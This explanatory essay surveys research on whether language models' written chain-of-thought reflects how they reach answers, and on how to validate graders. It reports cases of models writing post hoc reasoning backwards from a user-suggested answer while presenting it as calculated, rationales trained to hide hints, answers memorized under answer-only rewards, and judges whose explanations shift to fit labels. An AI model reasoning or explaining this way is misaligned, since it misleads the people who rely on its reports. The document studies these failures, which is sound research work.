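A probe can show that an answer is present in the activations, but not how the model arrived at it. *Attribution graphs* are an attempt to show this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked in roughly four steps:

1. Train a replacement model that approximates the original but has parts, called *features*, that often correspond to recognizable concepts.
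2. For one prompt, draw the active features as points and their effects on each other as arrows.
3. Remove the unimportant ones and group features with related meanings.
4. Suppress or swap those features in the original model, to check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", which then combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", so it had used the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

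Lindsey and colleagues also applied the method to written reasoning. They distinguished between reasoning that the model carries out, reasoning that it only claims to carry out, and reasoning that it works out backwards from an answer the user suggested.

Suppose the last step of a problem is to multiply some number by 5, and the user has suggested that the answer is 4. The model might calculate the number and then multiply it, or it might work backwards by dividing 4 by 5, writing 0.8 as though it had calculated it from the problem, and then confirming that 5 × 0.8 = 4. If the number really is 0.8, the written reasoning looks the same either way. An attribution graph could show which one the model did, because the user's suggestion would have produced the 0.8 only if the model worked backwards.

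A reader's comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about the research, compares this with how Claude writes rhymes. In one couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line ending in that word. Choosing the ending first is a sensible way to write verse, but it defeats the purpose of a calculation meant to check the user's answer.

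These case studies show that each kind of reasoning can occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. The replacement model also captures the original model imperfectly.

### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a model settles on pneumonia as soon as it processes the white patch, and then writes that the white patch points to pneumonia. A probe would predict the answer before the reasoning began, and truncating the chain would not change the answer. Both tests would suggest that the reasoning was post hoc, but the explanation correctly reports what led to the answer, and swapping the X-ray could confirm this. Lanham and colleagues also say that post hoc reasoning can be faithful.

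This is most likely with easy questions, which a model can answer without writing anything down. Truncation and probes then show that the chain was unnecessary, but not whether it was accurate. In Shen and colleagues' study, experts looking for faults in the text labeled 38% of chains on hard logic questions unfaithful, compared with 18% on easy ones. Boppana and colleagues, by contrast, found more performative reasoning on the easier benchmark. These results are compatible, because hard questions give a model more chances to skip a step or get one wrong, while easy ones make the steps less necessary.

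Two editing tests can also disagree about the same model and questions. In Cox and colleagues' anachronism test, removing the chain from Qwen 2.5 7B changed 6% of its answers, but a misleading chain changed 78%. Cox and colleagues conclude that the model had formed an answer early, but that a misleading chain could still change it. A researcher who ran only the misleading-chain test might have concluded that the model depended heavily on its chain.

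If a model still reaches the right answer after a tester inserts an error into its written reasoning, it may not have used that reasoning, or it may have used it and detected the error. The final answer is the same in both cases, so the tester has to read what the model wrote after the error.

An edited chain may also contain reasoning that the model would never have written. *LIFT* warns that an unnatural or inconsistent step can disturb the rest of the reasoning and the answer. Truncation adds no foreign text, but it makes the model answer earlier than it normally would. When Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes, up to a fifth of them may not have been plausible.

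Probes can mislead in both directions. On Cox and colleagues' logic questions, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 0.69, which suggests that the model's answer was not yet fixed when its reasoning began. But removing the chain changed none of its 50 answers, so the model may have been able to compute the answer just before giving it, without any written steps. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes performed near chance on their reasoning models, while probes that combined activations from the whole chain succeeded. A probe may therefore fail only because it is the wrong kind.

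Editing and activation studies agree most on when a chain of thought is likely to matter. In both Lanham and colleagues' truncation tests and Boppana and colleagues' probes, models relied less on written reasoning when questions were easier or models were larger. In Boppana and colleagues' study, making the model answer early gave much the same pattern as the probes, although the two methods work differently. *RFEval*'s mixed results on model size don't contradict this, because models lose points on that benchmark mostly for how they handle an argument they did not write.

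Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by using both kinds of evidence on the same chain. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes corrupting individual steps while tracking the model's internal states, to find which steps most influence the answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treated chains of thought as a way to interpret models. It recommends causal checks like these before anyone uses a chain that way.

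### A faithful chain can still be false

None of these tests checks whether the reasoning is true. In the television example, the altered chain includes the false claim that 20% of television owners have at least four sets. The model used that figure to calculate 6% and then changed its answer, so the false claim had an effect. A response that follows *RFEval*'s inserted argument about an enlarged heart and diagnoses heart failure would pass both of that benchmark's conditions, even though the heart on the X-ray is normal.

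Shen and colleagues found signs of the same difference when they compared their two model judges. The judge that penalized errors in individual steps usually matched the experts' faithfulness labels less well than the judge that assessed the whole chain. On biology chains from Llama 3.1, for example, the step judge scored 69.2 and the whole-chain judge scored 79.2. A chain can contain a mistake because the model made that mistake on the way to its answer. A reader has to check the question, which gives the figure as 24%, to see that the 20% is wrong.

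## What models learn from expert-looking reasoning

Developers teach models to reason partly by showing them worked solutions. A model could learn how to solve problems from these examples, or only what solutions sound like. To find out which, researchers have corrupted the content of the examples while keeping their form, or disrupted the order of the steps while keeping each step intact, and then tested what the model still learned.

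### Wrong examples in the prompt

The simplest way to show a model worked solutions is to put a few in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote such examples so that the reasoning no longer made sense. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The normal solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The altered one subtracts 32 from 42 to find that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 and 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

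They tested a version of GPT-3 on 800 grade-school math problems.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Reasoning in a scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Reasoning unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues say that examples with invalid reasoning kept 80–90% of the performance, but that performance includes the 15.4% the model scored without any reasoning to copy. Invalid reasoning still kept 24 of the 33 points that valid reasoning added, or 73%.

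Although the logic in the examples was bad, the model's own steps were valid in almost all of its right answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason in its earlier training, and that the examples mainly showed it to write steps that were relevant to the question and in a sensible order.

Reasoning models can copy too much from an example. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model working on a problem about multiples of 22 made from the digits 1 to 8. The example in the prompt split the same digits into two groups with sums of around 18, for a different purpose. The model then wrote that the digits in the odd and even positions must each add up to 18. This is true if the number uses each digit once, because the digits total 36 and no other pair of sums makes the number divisible by 11, though the paper treats it as a mistake. The model had copied a correct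 claim without the argument for it.

### Learning ChatGPT's style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, which means they trained existing models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were conversations that people had had with ChatGPT. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated around 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal or better.

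However, the imitators did no better on tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions than they had before the fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Adding more conversations didn't help. When asked how one method of training by trial and error improves on another, both ChatGPT and the best imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitator's was wrong throughout.

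The conversations were generally high quality, so copied errors don't explain this result. A few thousand good answers can show a model what an informed answer looks like, but they can't supply all the facts such answers draw on. The text-only model that wrote convincing descriptions of X-rays is a more extreme case, since no amount of text could have supplied the image.

Imitation worked much better when the examples covered the material on the test. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in one factual test, and fine-tuning on these greatly improved accuracy on that test. Starting from a larger model helped more than adding conversations. The models are old and small, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the experiment shows that a model's style can improve without its knowledge improving.

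### How STaR chooses which rationales to learn from

A model can also write its own training examples. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, used this loop:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write a rationale and an answer for every question in a large set.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, give it the right answer as a hint and ask for a rationale again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in that answer, but delete the hint.
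4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the improved model until accuracy stops rising.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, this raised a 6-billion-parameter model to 72.5%, or 68.8% without the hints. The same model scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone.

Nothing in the loop checks the reasoning. For example, one question asked where a person can gain knowledge other than at school or from text. The model wrote that the answer must be a place where someone can do that, and then that "the answer is meeting". It gave no reason for choosing "meeting", but that was the correct answer, so the rationale would pass the filter.

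Some rationales will also pass because the model guessed the answer correctly. The model started at 36.6% accuracy. If it guessed blindly whenever it couldn't reason soundly, over 40% of the answers that passed the first filter would be guesses. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that formats where a correct guess is likely yield many poor rationales, and call filtering them an open problem.

The hints raise a different concern. The model is given the answer before it writes a rationale in step 3, so the rationale is post hoc by design. Deleting the hint then trains the model to present the argument as though it had reached the answer unaided. Cue tests look for this same omission, but Zelikman and colleagues did not test whether the training made models more likely to omit hints from their explanations.

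In a variant where the model saw some hints during training, it learned to give the hinted answer regardless of the reasoning it had written. One question described a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued that people wait for flights at an airport, then gave the hinted answer, "train station".

The loop did make the rationales more convincing. When the original and trained models had both answered correctly, 20 crowdworkers were 30% more likely to prefer the trained model's rationale. This preference is evidence that the rationales became more plausible, but the reasoning may or may not have become sounder.

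### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 correct chains of thought from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in several ways, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each damaged version. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition-style math problems.

| Chains used for training | Average accuracy |
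|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct chains | 66.3% |
| Chains that all end in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude in their subtitle that "structure, not content, is what matters". They measure the losses against the full score, as Wang and colleagues did, but training on correct chains added only 9.6 points to that score. Training on chains with wrong answers lost 3.2 points, a third of the gain, and randomly changing 70% of the digits lost almost half of it. The losses are also noisy, since most of the 3.2 points came from one competition with 30 problems, where the model solved nine instead of 12.

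A single error can also make a chain of reasoning end in a wrong answer, so the model trained on those chains may still have learned mostly from sound steps.

When every digit in the training examples was random, the model did far worse than with no training, so the content of the examples did matter in that case. If the final answers were scrambled too, the model may have learned to give random answers. It may instead have learned to write random numbers in its working and then used them.

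Shuffling the reasoning steps left each step intact but removed the whole benefit. Over 92% of responses from the model trained on shuffled steps opened with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The model had learned the words used in careful reasoning but not how to connect the steps. "Structure" in this study so means something close to logical order, and the results don't support the idea that training on reasoning that merely looks right is enough.

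### Search records from the wrong maze

Natural language makes it hard to say exactly when reasoning is wrong. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search algorithm, A\*, solves such mazes by repeatedly exploring the square with the lowest value of

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the number of steps from the start to square *n*, and *h*(*n*) is the distance from there to the goal if there were no walls. A *trace* is the written record of this search. A program can replay a trace and reject it if, for example, it passes through a wall or leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

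The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some learned only the correct paths, and others learned to write the A\* trace before the path. A third group trained on *swapped* traces, where each maze kept its own correct path but was given the trace of an unrelated maze.

| Training examples | Accuracy on the same type of maze | Accuracy on cave-like mazes | Right answers with a valid trace (same type) |
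|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Correct trace, then path | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Swapped trace, then path | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |

Models trained on traces swapped in from different mazes did at least as well as models trained on the correct traces. The difference was larger for models trained on a type of cave-like maze, which scored 56.2% with correct traces and 89.1% with swapped ones.

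The swapped traces can't have helped by describing the search. Valmeekam and colleagues think their consistency helped instead. As the share of swapped traces grew, accuracy first fell and then recovered. Writing a trace may also let a model do extra computation. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from filler dots, but they had not trained their model to use them.

Even the models trained on correct traces often failed to follow the algorithm. In a separate test on mazes harder than those in training, only 51.8% of the correct answers came with a valid trace.

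These are tiny models that solve one kind of puzzle. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, but warn that the model's earlier training makes these results harder to interpret.

### Why good traces may still matter when a model uses them

A model that can learn from nonsense may still use the reasoning it writes to reach its answers, because what it learned from and how it uses its own text are separate questions.

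In Wang and colleagues' experiment, only the examples in the prompt contained bad reasoning. The model's own steps were valid and may well have helped it reach the answer. Testing this would require editing those steps rather than the examples.

In the maze experiment, the models trained on correct and swapped traces were equally accurate, but they may have used different methods. The model trained on swapped traces must have solved mazes without relying on the content of its traces, while the one trained on correct traces may have read the path off its trace.

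Suppose a developer trains one model on pneumonia cases paired with descriptions of each patient's own X-ray, and another on the same cases paired with descriptions of other patients' X-rays. Both might diagnose new patients equally well, perhaps because fever and cough are usually enough. The second model's descriptions would be worthless, but the first model might still use its descriptions to reach a diagnosis. To find out, a tester could change "consolidation in the right lower lobe" to "an enlarged heart" while the model was writing and see whether the diagnosis changed. When Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes this way into a model's reasoning about algebra problems, its answers often changed.

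Experiments on arithmetic give more evidence that models use what they write, although not necessarily all of it. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that cutting chains down to numbers and symbols had little effect on performance. A model multiplying two five-digit numbers did even better when special symbols with no meaning to a reader replaced the written results. So a chain can help a model by storing results, even if the sentences around them contribute little.

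### When rewarding right answers improves the reasoning

Developers now often train reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes successful attempts more likely. If an attempt needs only a right answer to succeed, this works much like STaR's filter. Whether the training favors sound reasoning depends on how often unsound reasoning also succeeds.

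When sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, keeping only the responses with right answers raises the share with sound reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer can therefore improve a model's reasoning without anyone reading it, although this helps less on questions with few answer options, where lucky guesses also earn the reward.

Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that such rewards do encourage correct reasoning, provided the model has the right foundations from earlier training, according to Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*

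Reinforcement learning made two maze models more accurate, but only one of them produced a right path with a valid trace more often. The model from the table that had learned correct traces went from solving 79.9% of mazes of its own type to 89.6%. The share of mazes with both a right path and a valid trace, calculated as accuracy times trace validity, rose from 78% to 88%. For the model that had learned correct traces on cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but that share fell from 46% to 39%.

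Filtering alone can't explain that fall, because every valid trace here leads to a correct path, so keeping only correct answers would never lower the share of valid traces. But training also changes how the model writes its traces, and a reward based only on the answer doesn't penalize errors that don't affect the path.

Rahman and colleagues studied when this kind of training carries over to new problems. In one test with only eight math problems, Llama-3.2-3B came close to its maximum reward after 55 training steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so after 302. By those steps, Llama had gained 10.8 percentage points on a separate math test and Qwen 29.7.

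A model judge then checked whether the reasoning given for right answers was enough to justify them. (Rahman and colleagues call this faithfulness, but the check covers whether the reasoning supports the answer, not whether it produced the answer.) Llama's reasoning supported its right answers much less often than Qwen's did, which suggests that Llama had memorized many of them. When the researchers replaced the answer keys with wrong answers, Llama's training reward rose almost as it had with the right keys.

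They then tried to repair Llama before the reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on 43,500 math problems, with either full reasoning or final solutions only. Training on full reasoning made the model's steps support its answers more often and led to larger gains on new problems. The gains were largest when the model had first trained on 52 billion tokens (pieces of words) of mathematical text.

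This is good evidence that full reasoning helps more than solutions alone. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning helped because it was sound, since the maze models also did far better with irrelevant traces than with none. Training a third version of Llama on chains from the wrong problems would help settle this. In science, the reasoning usually supported the answer in all the models, although the models differed in how well they learned.

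### Rewarding steps and supported claims

A developer could also reward the reasoning directly. A grader that checked each step would reject the empty rationale about the meeting, and a program like the maze checker could withhold the reward whenever a trace passed through a wall.

Zelikman and colleagues give one reason to want this. When they made the model sample more varied rationales, it more often reached right answers through wrong reasoning. After training on these rationales, its written arithmetic became meaningless and it stopped improving. More varied sampling mixes good and bad reasoning, and the maze models also did worse when good and bad traces were mixed. This may explain why training failed here but succeeded with swapped traces.

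There is also some evidence against rewarding steps. Valmeekam and colleagues note that DeepSeek rewarded only correct solutions when it trained R1-Zero, and that DeepSeek's tests hint that rewarding correct intermediate steps might be counterproductive. One possible reason is that a strict step checker penalizes useful false starts. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on the final solution and its explanation, without the exploratory steps that preceded them, scored 49.5%, below its accuracy before training.

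Rewarding a model for how well its individual claims are supported would encourage it to pad its explanations with true but irrelevant facts. A reward that avoided this would make explanations grounded, but not necessarily faithful.

### Is it imitation or reasoning?

These experiments bear on a dispute about what a chain of thought is. In *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, Shao and Cheng (2025) argue that asking for steps only constrains a model to imitate the form of reasoning. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, which leads it to write steps that resemble correct solutions in its training data. They reserve "true reasoning" for a process that handles abstract symbols and causes, stays logically consistent, and works on problems with an unfamiliar structure. They predict that a model that has copied the procedure for carrying digits would fail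 at addition in a completely new symbol system.

Their paper is theoretical, but the maze results are the best support for their view. The model trained on correct traces seems to have learned to write A\* traces without learning the algorithm itself. A\* works on any maze, so a model that had learned it should have solved cave-like mazes too, but this one solved none. In the separate test of difficulty, its accuracy also fell from 67.8% on mazes like those in training to 16.2% on the hardest.

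Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reply that imitation can be a way of reasoning. A reasoning model writes down steps, tests them, corrects some, and uses the result to solve problems it could not solve in one go. A person who works out 74 − 35 on paper also relies on what they have written. If a model's written steps do the same job, it is hard to see why learning them by imitation should disqualify them as reasoning, since many people learned to carry digits by copying a teacher.

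Kempt and Lavie accept that this reasoning is brittle and lacks common sense and grounding in the world. So the two sides agree about many of the failures, and part of their dispute is about what should count as reasoning. They disagree more about how models will perform in the future. Shao and Cheng think models will keep failing on structurally new problems, while Kempt and Lavie expect them to reason reliably through complex problems.

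*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between them. It distinguishes the symbols a model writes from their meaning in English. A model produces its text in many separate rounds of computation, and the symbols carry the state of the process from one round to the next. They can do this whether or not the English describes that process correctly. *Position* (2025) urges researchers to stop treating this text as a record of thinking and criticizes them for reading a sudden insight into an "aha" in DeepSeek-R1's output. This caution is reasonable because the models trained on shuffled steps wrote "Wait" before there was anything to reconsider.

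## Whether human and model graders can tell the difference

Crowdworkers gave high ratings to models trained to imitate ChatGPT, although these models had learned little beyond its style. Many scores for rationales depend on similar human judgments, and many others come from model judges. If good writing can mislead the grader, a high score may show only that a rationale is plausible.

### What people reward in an explanation

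Mishra and colleagues had crowdworkers compare GPT-3.5's database-backed rationales with human-written ones for the same 250 questions. Three workers judged each pair, and they preferred GPT-3.5's rationale 67.2% of the time. They found it more informative and better at refuting the other options, though also more repetitive. They rated the two about equally factual, so accuracy probably doesn't explain much of the preference.

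A separate program chose the answers, and GPT-3.5 then wrote post hoc rationales for them using only the question, the chosen answer and the retrieved facts. It had no information about how the program had reached its answers. Readers still preferred its rationales, which is good evidence that preference ratings don't measure faithfulness.

The workers also often disagreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.13 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The study included only questions the program had answered correctly, and the instructions told workers to treat the answer as correct even if they disagreed. The workers therefore never had to spot a convincing rationale for a wrong answer.

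Readers' ratings may also fail to predict whether an explanation is useful. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) had a small model, GPT-2, explain why each option in a set of everyday questions was right or wrong. A second model, BERT, then used the explanations to choose an answer. One version of GPT-2 had learned only to write explanations, while another had also learned to classify the options. Three of the researchers rated explanations from both versions for 200 samples.

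| | Explanations only | Explanations and classification |
|---|---|---|
| Rated as valid reasoning | 28.5% | 10.7% |
| Rated as factually correct | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| Rated as well formed | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| BERT's accuracy with these explanations | 46.0% | 46.8% |

BERT scored 33.8% without explanations, so both versions helped it, and by about the same amount despite the large difference in validity. The raters could still be right, because a false explanation can help a program for reasons unrelated to its argument. For example, one question asked how an archaeologist felt about artifacts he knew were fake. For the option "painful memories", the second version included an off-topic sentence about a person in fear of being embarrassed. Kunz and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used such words as hints about the other options.

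The raters also gave the less valid explanations slightly higher marks for form. People who know a task can therefore separate form from content to some extent, at least when they rate each separately and the questions are easy. The raters agreed moderately on the validity of GPT-2's explanations (an alpha of 0.43 to 0.48) but much less on the validity of human-written ones (0.18).

BERT's results show that relying on explanations can lower accuracy. When BERT was trained only on explanations written by people and then given GPT-2's, its accuracy fell to 25.3% with one version and 23.1% with the other, lower than it would have been with no explanations. It reached the 46% scores only after training on GPT-2's flawed explanations, from which it apparently learned when to discount them.

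### Trust after a wrong answer

Mishra and colleagues also tested what happens when GPT-3.5 explains wrong answers. They recruited 22 people at an industrial research lab, who each answered 15 questions. After answering each one, they saw the program's answer and GPT-3.5's rationale for it. The program was right 66% of the time for half the participants and 90% for the rest.

Participants with the less accurate program had less confidence in the rationales and considered them less reliable. They also thought less of the rationales even when they agreed with the answer, so the errors lowered their opinion of good rationales too. With 11 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

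These readers had a big advantage because the questions were about everyday matters and everyone had answered them before seeing the rationale. They agreed with the less accurate program 67% of the time and with the more accurate one 86%, close to how often each was right. A patient reading an explanation of an X-ray usually has no answer of her own to compare it with, so the study doesn't show that she would notice an error or lose trust because of it.

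The researchers then tried to stop the system from giving rationales for wrong answers. GPT-3.5 answered each question five times, and the system withheld the rationale if the most common answer differed from the program's. This caught 187 of 321 wrong answers (58%) on one set of questions and 110 of 155 (71%) on another. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that hiding some of the errors could make users trust the system more than they should.

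### Asking models to catch a bad reason for a right answer

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models recognize flaws they have put into their own explanations. They told ten models to answer a question correctly but justify the answer with wrong reasoning, without hinting that anything was wrong. They then showed each model its own response and asked whether the response gave the correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning. Other tests asked the models to give sound or incomplete reasons. The table shows how often a model's verdict matched what it had been told to write. Guessing would give 50%.

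| What the model had to write | Verdict matched |
|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasons | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reasons | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasons | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasons | 46% |

Models noticed wrong reasons less often when the answer was right. Results for right answers with wrong reasons ranged from 100% for GPT-4o and 93% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 67% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 47% for GPT-5. The standard error for GPT-5 implies a sample of only about 40 responses.

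I would not conclude that GPT-4o is the better grader. The matching verdict was "yes" in all four of these tests, so a model that always said yes would score 100%. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to separate a tendency to say yes from real consistency. A tester could do so by also asking whether sound reasoning is wrong and counting how often the model says yes.

GPT-5's low score is ambiguous too. The researchers checked that responses followed the required format, but not that the "wrong" reasons were wrong. If GPT-5 sometimes wrote a sound explanation despite the instruction, then reporting no flaw in it was correct.

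The same problem affects the 46% for incomplete reasons. The prompt included an example of what to write, in which the question was which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the answer was 11 because it "is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3". This reason is enough, since every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. The researchers call it incomplete because it doesn't rule out divisors such as 5, so a judge that correctly called it complete would lose a point.

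The study's title refers to a different result, that models that agreed with themselves more often also tended to repeat more of 215 medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. This held across models, but within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on it. With so few models, the link could have many causes. Still, a model that reviews its work with the same misconception that produced it will agree with itself and be wrong, so self-agreement is weak evidence that a rationale is sound.

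### Whether a judge names the planted error

A more controlled test is to plant a known error and see whether the judge finds it. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 2,092 pairs of short explanatory answers to questions in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. One answer in each pair was correct. GPT-4o wrote the other with one of four faults: a made-up fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overclaim, or a missing condition, such as which patients should not take a drug. Seven judges chose the better answer in each pair and explained their choice in two to four sentences.

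A judge can also be right for the wrong reason. To check for this, the researchers sampled 100 correct verdicts from each judge and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assess whether the judge's explanation named the error planted in the rejected answer. The explanation named the error in 622 of 700 cases, or 89%.

The rate seemed to vary much more on 245 harder pairs, but the estimates are too imprecise to rank the judges. They ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (95% interval 11% to 78%) to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (75% to 100%). These percentages are consistent with counts of only four out of nine explanations and 11 out of 12.

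The judges had more trouble with missing conditions. In another set of 139 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the faulty one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on this set, choosing correctly 76.3% of the time, but only 36.7% of the time when the fault was an omission. None of the seven judges scored above 57% on omissions, where guessing would give 50%. There were only 30 such pairs, so the differences between judges mean little. The general weakness makes sense, since a judge can see an extra true statement on the page but has to know the subject to notice that a condition is missing.

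Li and colleagues also tested whether presentation changed a judge's verdict. They rewrote answers in more formal, authoritative prose and, separately, padded the faulty answer to about twice its length without correcting it. The table shows how often a judge chose correctly both before and after each change.

| Judge | Formal rewrite | Faulty answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% |
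| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% |

Padding the faulty answer often led the two GPT-4o models to choose it but rarely misled Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the effect of length depends heavily on the judge. Swapping the order of the two answers changed GPT-4o's verdict about 13% of the time and Sonnet's about 3%. Only the faulty answer was padded, but both answers were apparently rewritten in a formal style. The high scores in the first column therefore don't show that judges would still choose the right answer if the wrong one were better written.

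### Labels that change a judge's reasons

A model judge's explanation of its verdict is itself a rationale, so researchers can run a cue test on it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare two summaries of the same document, one from a language model and one from an older program that extracts sentences. They kept the summaries the same and changed only the labels:

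- no labels
- correct labels showing which system wrote which summary
- the same labels swapped
- a credible-looking badge that carried no information
- swapped labels first, followed by the correct ones

A judge that relied on the text would give the same verdict for the same reasons, whatever the label. The researchers measured whether verdicts moved towards the summary that the label favored and, when the verdict stayed the same, whether the explanation changed to fit the label. In the pneumonia example, a grader whose explanation changed in this way might give the same mark whether the label says radiologist or student, but praise the "expert reading of the film" only when it says radiologist.

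Tapwal and colleagues report substantial rationalization of this kind with both labels and badges. They measure label-aligned language by comparing an explanation with descriptions of the two labels. This measure could therefore misclassify an explanation as rationalization when it discloses that the judge took the label into account.

To reduce the effect, the researchers made judges first write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source. The judges then had to score and rank the summaries from these notes alone, without editing them. The researchers report that this made judges much less sensitive to labels. The notes also give a human reviewer quotations to check. But a judge could already favor one summary when it writes the notes.

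### How to validate a grader

These studies suggest a procedure for testing a grader, whether a person or a model, before relying on its scores:

1. Collect rationales of the same kind that the grader will assess. Plant errors in some of them and leave the others sound.
2. Measure how often the grader catches the flawed ones and how often it passes the sound ones. A grader that flags everything does perfectly on the first measure and fails the second.
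3. Have experts label a sample of unaltered rationales without seeing the grader's verdicts, and measure agreement beyond chance.
4. Change the length, order and labels, and check that the verdicts stay the same.

Planted errors are useful because the tester knows the right answer, but the results depend on the errors' source. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's faulty answers to 200 of their questions with new ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judges' scores fell by 17.8 points on average, and by up to 40 points on made-up facts, even though GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors as about equally subtle. A grader that catches 80% of one set of planted errors may catch far fewer of the errors that models make on their own, so the experts' labels in the third step are still needed.

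### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can make a useless grader look good. If 90% of rationales are sound, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect expert 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall rates of "yes" and "no" but assigned them independently. The grader that passes everything has *p*ₒ = *p*ₑ = 0.90, so its kappa is 0.

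Li and colleagues checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels against those of a human annotator on 120 explanations.

| | Annotator: names the error | Annotator: does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6: names the error | 42 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6: does not | 10 | 68 |

They agreed on 110 of 120, so *p*ₒ = 0.917. Sonnet said yes to 35% of the explanations and the annotator to 43.3%, which gives

*p*ₑ = 0.35 × 0.433 + 0.65 × 0.567 = 0.52,

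*κ* = (0.917 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.83.

This agreement is high, but the annotator could see Sonnet's labels while deciding, which tends to increase agreement, so the researchers treat it as an upper bound. They also say that the true share of explanations naming the error is probably higher than the reported one, because all ten disagreements were cases where Sonnet had been too strict. That conclusion depends on the table's count of zero mistakes among the 42 explanations Sonnet accepted. Zero in 42 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, which would mean more than 40 mistakes among all 622 accepted explanations.

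A high kappa also doesn't show that two graders are right, since they may share a blind spot.

### Correcting a score for grader error

If testers know a grader's error rates, they can correct its total. Let *π* be the true share of flawed rationales, *s* the share of flawed ones that the grader flags, and *c* the share of sound ones that it passes. The grader's flags include the flawed rationales it catches and the sound ones it wrongly rejects, so the share it flags is

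*f* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *c*).

Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 20% of rationales, catches 80% of flawed ones and passes 90% of sound ones. The estimated true rate is

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14%.

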